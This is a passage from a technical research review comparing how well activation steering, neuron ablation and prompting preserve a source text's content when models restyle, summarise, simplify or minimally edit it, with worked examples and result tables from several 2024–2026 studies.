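| Identify and replace | Sonnet | 0.554 | 0.434 | 0.477 | 0.405 |
| Noise steering | Llama | 0.391 | 0.668 | 0.477 | 0.404 |
| Noise steering | Qwen | 0.575 | 0.566 | 0.593 | 0.315 |

On the CLASSE texts, steering with Qwen beat both local editors on both measures. On DREsS, steering with Qwen kept the most of the source but reached the intended score least often, and steering with Llama was level with Sonnet. This is the only comparison here in which steering sometimes preserves more of the source than local editing does. But the two methods ran on different models, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the method.

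## Can a steered model restyle a text in its prompt without losing content?

A steered model can restyle a text in its prompt and keep much of the meaning, but results vary widely between models, and an unsteered model with a good prompt sometimes keeps more. The direct evidence comes from two studies, from 2024 and 2026, in which researchers gave instruction-tuned models a source text to rewrite. Other researchers have steered summaries, feedback or answers to questions. They found side effects and possible remedies, but didn't measure how much of a source text survives a rewrite.

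### What changes when the source is in the prompt

In the tests against GYC, PPLM received only the first two words of each source. An instruction-tuned model can take the whole text in its prompt, along with a request to make it positive. Attention gives the model access to every source word as it generates, so it tends to reuse many of them even without steering. If steering begins after the prompt, the source's cached keys and values also stay unchanged.

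In the toy case, "service" had a logit of 2 without the source, and "spa" and "queue" had 1 each. Suppose that adding the source to the prompt raises the logit of "service" to 6. The table gives the probability that the model keeps "service".

| Shift towards positive sentiment | Source not in the prompt | Source in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| (0, 2) | 0.27 | 0.95 |
| (0, 6) | 0.01 | 0.27 |

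The shift that used to replace "service" most of the time now almost never does, although a strong enough shift still overrides the source. But "disappointed" is also in the prompt, and the model's tendency to copy makes that word harder to change too.

### Switching off neurons for the old style

In *Style-Specific Neurons for Steering LLMs in Text Style Transfer*, Lai, Hangya and Fraser (2024) set out to stop models from copying the input instead of restyling it. When they asked the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA-3 to make polite sentences impolite, 34 per cent of its outputs were identical to the input.

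Their method changes individual neurons, which here means single numbers inside the feed-forward networks that process each token after attention. It works as follows:

1. Run texts in the old style and the new style through the model, and list the neurons with positive activations for each.
2. Keep the most active neurons in each list. The number, between 500 and 10,000, comes from validation data.
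3. Remove every neuron that appears in both lists.
4. Set the remaining old-style neurons to zero while the model writes.

The third step is necessary because styles share many neurons. The neurons that an earlier method selected for Democratic and Republican texts overlapped by nearly 95 per cent.

Switching off the old-style neurons raised the share of polite sentences that became impolite from 14.8 to 19.4 per cent. It also raised perplexity from 92 to 105, a sign of less fluent text. Switching off the new-style neurons instead cut the share that became impolite to 9.3 per cent.

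To repair the fluency, Lai and colleagues added contrastive decoding, which compares each word's probability at the final layer with its probability at an earlier one:

score(w) = log( p_final(w) / p_earlier(w) )

The earlier layer is whichever of a few late layers has predictions that differ most from the final ones. The stated aim is to restrain new-style words that appear suddenly in the last layers. Taken literally, the formula favours such words. A word whose probability rises from 0.01 to 0.20 scores 3.0, while one that stays at 0.20 scores 0. This may explain why the extra step increased style accuracy in detoxification from 52.6 to 55.4 per cent.

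The full method had higher style accuracy and lower perplexity than unsteered LLaMA-3 in all 12 directions tested. The table shows four of them. The content score is the cosine similarity between source and rewrite, multiplied by 100.

| Rewrite | Style accuracy, unsteered | Style accuracy, steered | Content, unsteered | Content, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite to impolite | 14.8% | 23.3% | 89.1 | 82.5 |
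| Toxic to neutral | 47.7% | 55.4% | 73.5 | 75.9 |
| Shakespearean to modern | 63.8% | 73.4% | 78.8 | 77.2 |
| Negative to positive | 52.8% | 54.7% | 74.5 | 74.2 |

The largest drop in content is in the first row, where copying had inflated the unsteered score. If 34 per cent of the unsteered outputs were copies with a similarity of 100, the rest averaged about 83.5. Much of the drop to 82.5 could therefore come from the steered model copying less often.

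An average can still hide content lost in individual outputs. Given "It's hot, open the window", unsteered LLaMA-3 produced "It's hot, please open the window", while the steered model produced "Do you mind if I open the window?" The steered version, which Lai and colleagues present as a success, is polite, but the speaker now offers to open the window instead of asking someone else to, and no longer mentions the heat.

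### A3S: several directions for one author's style

An author's style combines many habits, which makes it a poor fit for a single direction. Tran, Bao and Carpuat (2026), in *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?*, built a method called A3S that computes a separate direction for each of four aspects: figurative language, tone, perspective and structure. It needs a sample of the author's writing and no training:

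1. The model rewrites the sample so that one aspect becomes the opposite, for example by replacing figurative language with literal language. It is told to keep the meaning and the other aspects. It does this four times for each aspect.
2. For each rewrite, the program subtracts its average activation from that of the original sample. Averaging the four differences gives the direction for that aspect.
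3. The program merges the four directions into one vector.
4. It searches for a suitable strength for each text, then adds the vector at a block of layers while the model rewrites the source.

A plain average can cancel out aspects that push in opposite directions. A3S instead weights each direction sₖ before adding them:

s = Σ (Rₖ + Aₖ) ⊙ sₖ

Rₖ is larger for coordinates where aspect k has a larger value than the others, Aₖ measures how well aspect k agrees with the others overall, and ⊙ means coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication. Suppose two aspects have the directions (3, 2) and (3, −1). Their average is (3, 0.5), so the second coordinate is a sixth of the first. Their weighted sum is about (6.7, 1.6), so the second coordinate is nearly a quarter of the first, and the sum preserves more of what distinguishes the aspects.

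The directions conflict in practice. They all shared a large common component, but after Tran and colleagues removed it, the two directions were partly opposed in 60 per cent of the pairs. Some of the conflict may come from imperfect rewrites. When another language model checked which aspect had changed most, it named tone in 94 per cent of the tone rewrites but structure in only 26 per cent of the structure rewrites.

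A3S chooses the steering strength by raising it until the output starts repeating itself or fails to end, then lowering it and refining the setting. The search also penalises departures from the unsteered model's predictions. This gives some protection against losing content, because the unsteered model has the source in its prompt, but the search doesn't compare the output with the source directly.

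Tran and colleagues tested A3S with Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B on Reddit posts, tweets and longer pieces of writing. The seven baselines were four kinds of prompt, TinyStyler (a small model trained for this task), and two steering methods that use a single direction. One steering method contrasts the author's texts with texts in other styles, and the other, StyleVector, contrasts them with neutral texts. Zhang, Liu and colleagues introduced StyleVector in *Personalized Text Generation with Contrastive Activation Steering* (2025) to imitate a user's past writing.

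The table gives the similarity between source and rewrite for six of the eight methods. The register prompt, from the 2025 work on register analysis, first has the model describe the linguistic features of the author's writing.

| Method | Reddit, Llama | Reddit, Qwen | Tweets, Llama | Tweets, Qwen | Long texts, Llama | Long texts, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
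| Register prompt | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| Vector against other styles | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| StyleVector | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| TinyStyler (own model) | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| A3S | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.86 |

With Qwen, A3S kept more of the source than the other two steering methods on all three collections. With Llama, it did so only on the long texts, and on tweets it kept less than every other method in the table except the simple prompt. The simple prompt did badly because the model often copied the author's sample instead of rewriting the source.

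With Qwen, the register prompt kept more of the content of tweets and long texts than A3S did, but it changed the style less. On one measure of similarity to the author's style, A3S scored 0.68, 0.76 and 0.72 on the three collections, compared with 0.53, 0.43 and 0.61 for the prompt. The prompt's tweets averaged 3.5 times the length of their sources, compared with 1.2 times for A3S, so the prompt must have added material that barely lowers the content score. Its rewrites of long texts were only 1.25 times as long as the sources, which makes its content score of 0.93 there more convincing.

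Readers preferred A3S to TinyStyler in 114 of 185 untied comparisons. They did not compare A3S with the register prompt, the method closest to it in preserving the source text. They also judged each rewrite as a whole, so their preferences do not measure how well it kept the content.

On a development set of Reddit posts, A3S scored higher than a single direction on style (0.49 versus 0.06) but lower on content (0.69 versus 0.80). Replacing the weighted merge with a plain average lowered both scores, to 0.44 for style and 0.66 for content. The weighted merge therefore improved the trade-off but did not remove it.

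### Steering sparse features by gradient

In *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features*, Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas (2026) use PPLM's gradient search but apply it to the queries, which determine what each token takes from the earlier text. The stored keys and values at that layer stay the same. They first break each query into features with a sparse autoencoder so that they can change a few features without changing the rest.

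For every target class, such as "short path", the program first averages the features of training examples to get a prototype c. It then takes these steps:

1. The model writes an ordinary answer, and the autoencoder converts its queries into features z.
2. The program computes the squared distance d from z to each prototype and turns the distances into probabilities.
3. It changes z in the direction that raises the probability of the target class, and repeats this until the gradient is close to zero.
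4. It converts z back into queries, and the model continues from there.

The probability of the target class T is

P(T | z) = exp(−d_T) / Σ exp(−dⱼ)

and the gradient of its logarithm works out as 2 · (c_T − Σ Pⱼcⱼ), the difference between the target prototype and a weighted average of all the prototypes. Suppose the prototypes are (0, 0) and (2, 0), the second is the target, and z is (1, 5). Both classes have a probability of 0.5, so the gradient is (2, 0). A step of half that size moves z to (2, 5) and raises the target's probability to 0.98. The second feature stays at 5 because the prototypes do not differ there. Replacing z with the target prototype would have erased it.

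This property is attractive for rewriting, but none of the tests involved restyling a source. In one test, the model had to find a short, safe or long path through a grid. For safe paths with Qwen, the method succeeded in 15.2 per cent of cases, and 20.1 per cent of its paths were invalid. A prompt with examples succeeded in 3.7 per cent of cases, and 55.5 per cent of its paths were invalid. The other baselines added fixed vectors to the residual activations, attention heads or queries, or ran the gradient search without the autoencoder.

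In another test, the model wrote feedback on computer code at one of six levels of complexity, from recalling facts to creating something new. GPT-4o assigned 25.4 per cent of the outputs to the intended level, compared with 22.2 per cent for ordinary steering vectors. Guessing would give 16.7 per cent, so control was weak. The closest measure to a content score was whether the feedback engaged with the code. Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas report that their method scored best on this measure for nearly all the levels, but engaging with the code is a much looser requirement than rewriting a text faithfully.

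One variant tried to keep the features near their original values z₀:

maximise log P(T | z) − γ · ‖z − z₀‖²

The penalty for moving away from the original activation kept the output at the model's default because it also restricted the features that had to change. About 80 per cent of the feedback intended for the "evaluate" level was at the intended level, compared with only 1.6 per cent for "remember". A penalty for moving away from a source text would have the same problem unless it distinguished content from style.

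### What steering does to summaries

Summaries test factual accuracy more strictly, because the model should not contradict the document in its prompt. They are less useful for measuring omissions, since a summary is supposed to leave things out. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026) steered summaries of chat conversations, news articles and scientific papers. They used 13 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters and built each vector from pairs of contrasting texts, with about 100 pairs for most attributes.

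Steering changed the sentiment, readability and topical focus of the summaries. It rarely produced toxic text until the strength was high enough to damage the writing, probably because safety training had taught the models to avoid toxic text. Quality fell substantially for all attributes at strengths beyond 2 in either direction (a strength of 1 adds the plain difference of averages). The summaries first invented facts that suited the attribute, then broke down into repeated words.

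A language model rated 250 summaries from 0 to 1 for faithfulness to the source. It also rated their simplicity, which changed with the steering strength, so the steered attribute was evidently readability.

| Steering strength | Faithfulness | Simplicity |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.68 | 0.06 |
| −1 | 0.89 | 0.17 |
| 0 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 1.5 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.84 |

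A strength of 0.5 achieved as much simplicity as any setting and cost little faithfulness. Going further only added errors.

Steering sentiment caused more contradictions than steering readability. The researchers read 25 news summaries per setting and counted those that contradicted the article. For a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, sentiment steering raised the count from 4 to 10 at a strength of −1.5 and to 9 at 1.5. For the model with 8 billion parameters, the count rose from 1 to 3 at −1.5 and to 4 at 1.5. Steering readability to −1.5 led to 7 contradictions in the smaller model and 2 in the larger. The samples are small, but the pattern makes sense because a positive summary of bad news has to leave out, reinterpret or invent something. For example, an unsteered summary said an airline faced criticism over its flights in Ukrainian airspace. When steered towards positive sentiment,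 the model wrote that the airline had been praised for reassuring its passengers.

Prompting alone had almost no effect on quality, but in small models it changed the attributes less than steering did. For the 1-billion-parameter Llama, sentiment (on a scale from −1 to 1) was −0.08 with a neutral prompt, 0.27 with a prompt for positive sentiment, and 0.79 with steering at a strength of 2. In larger models, prompting and steering had similar effects.

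Combining prompting with steering gave the strongest control. With a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, a suitable prompt and a steering strength of 0.5 moved sentiment about as far as a strength of 1.5 did without the prompt. At the same strength, adding the prompt could lower quality, particularly above 1. The benefit comes from needing less steering, since the prompt already states the desired change and a weak vector is enough to reinforce it. Braun and colleagues therefore recommend the combination at moderate strengths.

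### Changes in discourse

A steered summary can be accurate and still differ from the unsteered one in ways nobody requested. In *When Steering Shifts Discourse*, Adarsh, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for unrequested changes in three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters. The models answered questions without a source text. Each question had two opposing options, such as a small reward now or a larger one later, and steering pushed the models towards one of them.

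The researchers had a language model compare steered with unsteered answers and list the differences. After merging duplicates, they had the model rate 26 properties in every answer as absent (0), moderate (1) or strong (2). They kept the 15 properties for which the model's ratings agreed well enough with a person's. These include formality, ambiguity, contradiction, repetition, depth of reasoning and the use of evidence.

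Of 495 tests, each covering one property, one model and one set of questions, 424 showed a significant change. Ambiguity increased in 94 per cent of its tests and contradiction in 91 per cent. Formality fell in 46 per cent of its tests and rose in 30 per cent. Perplexity did not correlate strongly with any of the properties, so a fluency check based on it would miss most of these changes.

Adarsh and colleagues then tried to correct six of the properties with a second vector:

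h ← h + α · v_b + s · β · v_d

Here v_b steers the behaviour, and v_d is the average difference between answers that strongly show the property and answers without it. The sign s determines whether the property is added or removed. The strength β is proportional to the size of α, so stronger steering gets a stronger correction.

If the two vectors overlap, the correction also changes the behaviour. One version removes the overlap from v_d first. For example, if v_b is (0, 2) and v_d is (2, 1), it uses (2, 0), which does not change the behaviour coordinate. Another version adds v_d at a different layer. Both worked about as well as the plain version.

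The correction restored the original score in 78 per cent of cases. It worked for 93 per cent of changes in evaluative language but only 48 per cent of changes in repetition. The intended behaviour survived in about 93 per cent of the successful corrections, so the correction achieved both goals in roughly 72 per cent of all cases. The lowest survival rate for the behaviour was 61 per cent, when the researchers added formality in Qwen.

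These results come from favourable conditions. The researchers corrected only answers that had moved from one end of the scale to the other, and only one property at a time. They also tried several correction strengths for each answer and counted a success if any of them worked, so the success rate with a fixed strength should be lower. The researchers read 484 of the corrected answers and found no obvious defects in 74 per cent and repetition in 16 per cent.

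In a rewrite, the approach could help keep a complaint formal while its sentiment changes. It could not restore a lost name or date, because a formality vector contains no information about the content of a particular source.

### Removing content from the direction

Some drift comes from the steering vector, because a difference of averages can include topic as well as sentiment. Matching the texts for content removes much of this drift. For example, if each complaint has a positive version about the same service, the topic largely cancels when the averages are subtracted.

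A3S gets matched texts by having the model rewrite the author's own sample. Its test also roughly compares matched and unmatched extraction for rewriting. StyleVector, which Zhang and colleagues designed to separate an author's style from the content of past texts, kept more of the source than the vector computed against other styles in four of the six combinations of model and collection. The methods differ in other ways, so the matching may not explain the whole difference.

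Writing matched texts is difficult for attributes such as conceptual complexity, where an expert's explanation contains ideas that a beginner's leaves out. Wang, Yao and Chen (2026), in *Causal-Steer*, avoid the need for pairs by giving the same input to two versions of a model. They train a small addition to the model's weights, called a LoRA, to distinguish formal from informal texts. For each formal text d, they then compute

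Δv = f(M_formal, d) − f(M_base, d)

where f is the average activation over the tokens the model generates, M_base is the original model and M_formal is the model with the LoRA. Since d is the same in both terms, its content largely cancels. The program keeps the eight main directions in which these differences vary and takes a robust average that limits the influence of unusual texts.

A vector can carry content even when the inputs are identical. If the formal training texts are mostly about law and the informal ones about sport, the LoRA could learn to make legal topics more likely, and that bias would remain after the subtraction. The training objective makes this less likely by contrasting many different texts, but it can't rule it out.

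The study tested open-ended answers and continuations, so it did not test whether the method would preserve a source text. On questions that call for an explanation, Qwen2.5-7B's answers scored 8.42 out of 10 for difficulty when steered towards complexity and 2.77 when steered towards simplicity. Scientific accuracy was 8.59 for the complex answers but 6.85 for the simple ones. With Llama-3.1-8B, the simple answers scored only 4.06 for accuracy. Simplification therefore still damaged the content, despite the better extraction.

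### Adapting the strength to the text

A fixed strength pushes a sentence that is already positive as hard as one that is negative. A3S avoids this by searching for a separate strength for each input, and it is the only adaptive method in this report that was tested on rewriting. On Reddit posts, it matched the style score of the best fixed strength while keeping more of the source. The search takes several extra passes through the model, and A3S still applies the same strength to every token in a rewrite.

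Braun and colleagues adjust the steering strength for each token. They place the current activation on a line where the average negative example is at 0 and the average positive example is at 1, and they do not steer tokens that land above 1. This reduced the damage to summaries but often weakened the intended change too. Average control over sentiment did not fall in summaries of conversations, but control over readability fell noticeably in summaries of scientific papers.

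*In-Distribution Steering* describes a more gradual rule. It collects activations from examples that show the target behaviour, reduces them to their main directions, and measures their spread. For every layer and token, it then solves

maximise α, subject to D(h + α · v) ≤ ε

where D is the distance from the centre of the target examples, measured relative to their spread, and 95 per cent of those examples lie within ε. The solution is a quadratic formula, so the program does not need to generate several texts to find it.

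Suppose negative activations are centred on (1, 0) and positive ones on (1, 2), the spread is equal in both directions, and ε is 1. The table shows how far each rule moves the sentiment coordinate.

| Current activation | Braun and colleagues' rule | In-distribution rule |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | +2 | +3 |
| (1, 1.5) | +2 | +1.5 |
| (1, 2.5) | 0 | +0.5 |
| (1, 4) | 0 | −1 |

The in-distribution rule moves each activation to the far edge of the positive region, so it steers even text that is already more positive than average. This suits someone who wants as much of the attribute as possible, but a rewrite usually needs only enough to change the label. If no strength brings the activation into the region, the rule uses the strength that gets closest.

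In open-ended generation, this rule had the best average steering score on all six models, but its perplexity was somewhat higher than with a fixed strength of 1. The tests did not measure whether content survived, and an activation that is normal for positive reviews could still belong to a review of a different subject.

In *UniSteer*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) take the current activation as the starting point and let a trained network decide how to change it. The network learns to turn random noise into realistic activations for a description such as "Be concise". During training, it sees points on a straight line between noise a₀ and a real activation a₁:

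aₜ = (1 − t) · a₀ + t · a₁

It learns to predict the velocity a₁ − a₀ from the point, the time t and the description. To edit an activation, the program runs this process backwards from t = 1 to t = 1 − λ under a description of the current text, then forwards to t = 1 under a description of the target. The edit strength λ sets how far back it goes, so at λ = 0 the activation does not change.

Suppose, for simplicity, that the velocity is always (0, −1) for negative text and (0, 1) for positive text, and the current activation is (1, −1). With λ = 0.5, moving backward along the negative velocity gives (1, −0.5), and then moving forward along the positive velocity gives (1, 0). With λ = 1, the final result is (1, 1). The first coordinate doesn't change because the two velocities have the same first component. In a real network, the velocity depends on the activation, so the size and direction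 of the change can differ from token to token even though λ is fixed.

This method does not directly compare the output with the source either, because the starting activation reflects only what the model has represented of the source text at that point. Shi and colleagues trained it on data from about 270,000 examples and tested it on personas, truthful answers, specific concepts and instructions with several constraints. It produced the target persona more strongly than the baselines on all three models, but none of the tests involved rewriting an existing text.

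## Do models that are only prompted to rewrite keep the source better?

Prompting, the usual way to get a text rewritten, does not directly edit the model's activations. It avoids the damage that strong steering does, but prompted rewrites still drift from the source. Models change an author's conclusion while correcting grammar, and they often make tentative claims sound certain. Explicit instructions to preserve the source and training that penalises unnecessary edits both reduce some of this drift.

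### Essays revised for grammar

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) compared models' edits with people's edits to the same texts. They used 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021. An expert had commented on each draft, and the student had then revised it. They had GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku revise the same drafts under five different instructions, with and without the expert's comments, and measured how far each revision moved the essay's embedding.

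The students' revisions moved the essays a short distance in various directions. The models' general revisions moved them further and mostly in the same direction, much as if someone had added one steering vector to every essay.

Asking only for grammar corrections led to much smaller changes. Without the expert's comments, the shift was between 0.010 and 0.013 for the three models. With the comments, it was 0.033 for Gemini and 0.042 for GPT-5 mini. Some of this larger shift may come from following the expert's advice, because the comments also dealt with claims and evidence, which conflicted with the request to correct only grammar. The paper's main claim about grammar edits refers to the version with comments.

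A revision can change a writer's conclusion even when the average shift is small. One student wrote that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". Claude's grammar revision removed "perhaps" and added that the country would be ready once it could introduce the cars efficiently.

The study also reports large changes from "minimal" edits, but that prompt only asked the model to rewrite the essay and "keep to a similar word count". The researchers compared word frequencies using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two texts use the same words equally often. It was about 0.2 to 0.3 for the students' revisions and 0.57 to 0.62 for the models' minimal ones. Claude's minimal revisions changed the vocabulary more than its general ones did (0.57 versus 0.48). These figures show how much models change an essay when they aren't told to keep its wording, so they don't test whether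 models can make minimal edits.

### Attributes that change together

Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, measured unrequested changes to reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. They scored each attribute from 0 to 1, so that every text is a point in a four-dimensional space and every request is a move from one point to another. They split a rewrite's error into two parts:

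miscalibration = error along the requested direction / size of the requested change

orthogonality = movement at right angles to the request / total movement

Suppose a text has a difficulty of 0.3 and a formality of 0.4, and a user asks for a difficulty of 0.7 with the same formality. If the rewrite has a difficulty of 0.5 and a formality of 0.6, it has covered half the requested distance, so miscalibration is 0.5. Formality has also risen by 0.2, out of a total movement of 0.28, so orthogonality is 0.71.

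The researchers tested 64 source texts with 32 goals each. Llama-3.3-70B had the lowest orthogonality of any model in a single attempt, with a median of 0.718, so its typical rewrite moved about as far sideways as towards the goal. Larger models came closer to the requested amount of change but had similar side effects. Each request covered three of the four attributes, so some of the sideways movement could be a wrong mix of requested changes. In a simpler test that avoided this problem, the researchers asked for harder text without asking for a change in formality, and formality tended to rise too. Requests that went against this link, such as those for harder but less formal text, had a median error of 0.535, compared with 0.404 for requests that followed it.

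Better prompts did little to reduce side effects. The researchers tried giving Llama-3.1-8B detailed instructions, asking it to explain its edits, and telling it not to change anything else. Removing the warning against other changes and adding specific instructions reduced miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.444, but orthogonality, which measures side effects, remained high under every prompt.

Generating several rewrites and keeping the best one worked better. With four attempts, the 8-billion-parameter model had a lower median error than any model had with one attempt, including GPT-4.1 (0.404 versus 0.429). The model could therefore produce good rewrites but rarely did, and each doubling of the number of attempts lowered the error by at most 0.031.

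The researchers also trained the 8-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well. This test covered only difficulty and formality, and the table gives averages.

| Model | Total error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Before training, best of 128 | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Trained to reduce sideways movement only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |
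| Trained to reduce total error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |

Training reduced the total error by more than half, but side effects did not fall. The untrained model had few side effects partly because it returned 13.2 per cent of the texts unchanged. Training stopped this copying and lowered the average BLEU score against the source from 0.864 to 0.529. Chang and colleagues see this as a sign that the model had learned to make the requested changes. It is also a warning for anyone who wants to keep the source, because the reward did not cover the source's wording or facts, and a rewrite could lose every name and date and still have the right difficulty and formality.

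### From "may" to "is"

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, tested whether rewrites keep the source's degree of certainty. Five models paraphrased 397 sentences reporting scientific findings and rewrote them as news. The same models paraphrased 800 sentences from radiology reports and simplified them for patients. GPT-5.4 mini judged whether the source or the rewrite sounded more certain. People often disagree about this, but its ratings matched the human consensus better than the average annotator's did.

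| Task | Rewrites with changed certainty, range across models |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase a scientific finding | 37.5–64.0% |
| Rewrite a finding as news | 44.3–75.3% |
| Paraphrase a radiology sentence | 24.3–38.3% |
| Simplify a radiology sentence | 12.5–26.8% |

Most of the models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. In one case, a report gave lung disease as one possible explanation for what a scan showed, and the paraphrase named it as the cause. Repeated paraphrasing made the problem worse in the medical texts. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20 per cent of the sentences after one paraphrase and 40 per cent after five.

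Random sampling does not explain these changes. When the models always picked the most probable token, they changed the certainty of the text more often, mostly by raising it. Larger models did not reliably solve the problem. In the news task, the rate fell from 74.8 per cent with Claude Haiku 4.5 to 55.7 per cent with Opus 4.7, but GPT-5.4 did slightly worse than its smallest version.

The researchers then added instructions to preserve the meaning, avoid unsupported content and keep the level of certainty. Together these reduced the share of paraphrases that changed the level of certainty from 50.6 to 40.1 per cent, and the share of news rewrites that did so from 64.3 to 41.9 per cent. Only the instruction about certainty roughly balanced increases and decreases. That removes a bias across many texts, but any one rewrite still has about a 40 per cent chance of changing how certain the text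 sounds.

### Checking a rewrite with another model

One possible safeguard is to have another model reject rewrites that change the meaning. Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, tested how reliable such judges are. Kaliutau planted one change in each of 80 passages, such as replacing "roughly 1.5 percent" with "exactly 1.5 percent". The judges saw each change in the otherwise untouched passage, and again in a version where Gemma 4 had reworded everything except the altered sentence. In a third condition, they saw the reworded version along with a checklist of details to compare, such as certainty, frequency and scope. They should have rejected the altered passage every time.

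| Judge | Approved, rest untouched | Approved, rest reworded | Approved, reworded with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 76 | 61 of 77 | 19 of 80 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 73 | 60 of 77 | 1 of 78 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1 of 78 | 27 of 78 | 0 of 78 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 of 74 | 18 of 78 | 0 of 77 |

The same altered sentence passed a model's check far more often when the text around it had also changed. DeepSeek approved one passage despite noting a "minor 'often' to 'always' shift". Studies that use a model to score content preservation may therefore underestimate drift more for methods that rewrite the whole text, by steering or prompting, than for local editing.

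The checklist helped all four judges. But the test included no faithful paraphrases of whole passages, so it cannot show how many good rewrites the checklist would also reject.

In the experiment, Gemma had instructions to keep every fact and qualification, but a review of 24 of its rewrites found a possible further change of meaning in 20. These changes could account for some of the rejections and approvals. The sample is too small to estimate a general rate. Gemma also had to reword every other sentence, which leaves more room for error than a light edit.

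### Code with a known smallest repair

It is hard to say how much of a prose rewrite was unnecessary, because nobody knows the smallest edit that would have worked. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, avoided this problem by using code. They took 400 working Python functions and introduced one or two small bugs into each. Undoing the bugs is then a known minimal repair, and any further editing counts as excess:

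excess = distance(model's repair, buggy code) − distance(minimal repair, buggy code)

Both distances are normalised edit distances over tokens. If the minimal repair of a 100-token function replaces one token and the model replaces 21, the excess is 0.21 − 0.01 = 0.20.

The average excess across current models was 0.195, counting only repairs that passed the tests. One bug needed a one-line change, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60. In an audit of 100 repairs with a large excess, 82.3 per cent of the clear cases contained unnecessary edits, most commonly extra safety checks and rewritten calculations. Models often made changes to improve the whole function when only a small bug needed fixing.

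The researchers then added a request to "keep as much of the original code as possible". Average excess fell to 0.131, and the share of repairs that passed the tests rose by 2.3 percentage points. Excess fell in all 50 model configurations. It fell from 0.299 to 0.159 for GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, but only slightly for Claude Opus 4.7, which already made small edits.

They also trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to make smaller repairs, then tested it on types of bug not in the training data. The last column shows the change in the model's score on a general coding test.

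| Training method | Tests passed | Excess | General coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating minimal repairs | 45.8% | −0.008 | −14.9 points |
| Imitating its own smallest working repairs | 78.0% | 0.107 | −6.9 points |
| Preferring small working repairs to large ones | 78.7% | 0.092 | −4.6 points |
| Reinforcement learning | 78.2% | 0.050 | +0.6 points |

The model that imitated minimal repairs overfit to its training bugs and failed to repair most others. Reinforcement learning gave the best balance between repairing bugs and avoiding unnecessary edits. A working repair received a reward of 0.1 minus the excess, and a failed repair received −0.2, so a working repair with an excess above 0.3 scored worse than a failure. Rewarding only working code gave an excess of 0.189, so the penalty for unnecessary edits was essential. Chang and colleagues' reward had no such penalty.

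### How far the result carries over to prose

Asking models to preserve the code improved both measures because the original function was correct apart from the bug, so staying close to it also made a working repair more likely. In a sentiment rewrite, preserving the wording conflicts with changing the sentiment, because words like "disappointed" have to change. Tests also detect many harmful edits to code, while a wrong date in a polite letter may go unnoticed.

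The closest match in prose is grammar correction that fixes only clear errors, where the original is also mostly right and models also tend to overcorrect. *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction* (2025) attributes this to training that favours fluent text. *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (2026) cites earlier evidence that prompt wording alone can move GPT models between minimal corrections and broader polishing, which agrees with the code result. *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction* (2026) instead uses a vote on each edit, with a higher threshold keeping only the edits in which the model is more confident.

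Models also preserve Python unusually well. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested 19 models by having them edit documents from 52 fields and then undo each edit, for example by splitting a ledger into categories and merging it again. After ten such round trips, 17 models had kept the Python files essentially intact. Python was the only field in which most models managed this, and they did worse on natural-language documents. Across all fields, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 lost an average of about 25 per cent of the content. Newer models may lose less, but the size of the improvement in code is a poor guide to how much the same instruction would help in prose.

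Giving a model editing tools did not help in that study. GPT-5.4 kept 71.5 per cent of the content when it returned whole files and 68.3 per cent when it could use tools. The models often used the tools to write out whole files again, even though the tools allowed local edits.

### Asking for the smallest edit that changes a label

Counterfactual edits are harder because the text must change but stay close to the source. In the tests by Mayne and colleagues described earlier, more reasoning and different prompt wordings did not remove the conflict between these two goals.

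For the easier case of film reviews, Kalyvas and colleagues had each model classify a review, change it as little as possible to reverse the label, and classify the result. With the basic prompt, the model did this in a fresh conversation. A second prompt kept the original classification in the conversation, and a third had the model list the decisive words before changing them. The table shows results for the largest model in each family. Closeness is 1 minus the normalised edit distance, and the last column gives the share of edits inside passages that people had marked as evidence for the label.

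| Model and prompt | Label changed | Closeness | Edits to marked evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, basic | 82.4% | 0.88 | 44% |
| Llama 70B, same conversation | 96.0% | 0.86 | 48% |
| Llama 70B, list words first | 89.4% | 0.92 | 58% |
| Qwen 72B, basic | 94.0% | 0.78 | 54% |
| Qwen 72B, same conversation | 84.9% | 0.87 | 61% |
| Qwen 72B, list words first | 82.9% | 0.89 | 60% |

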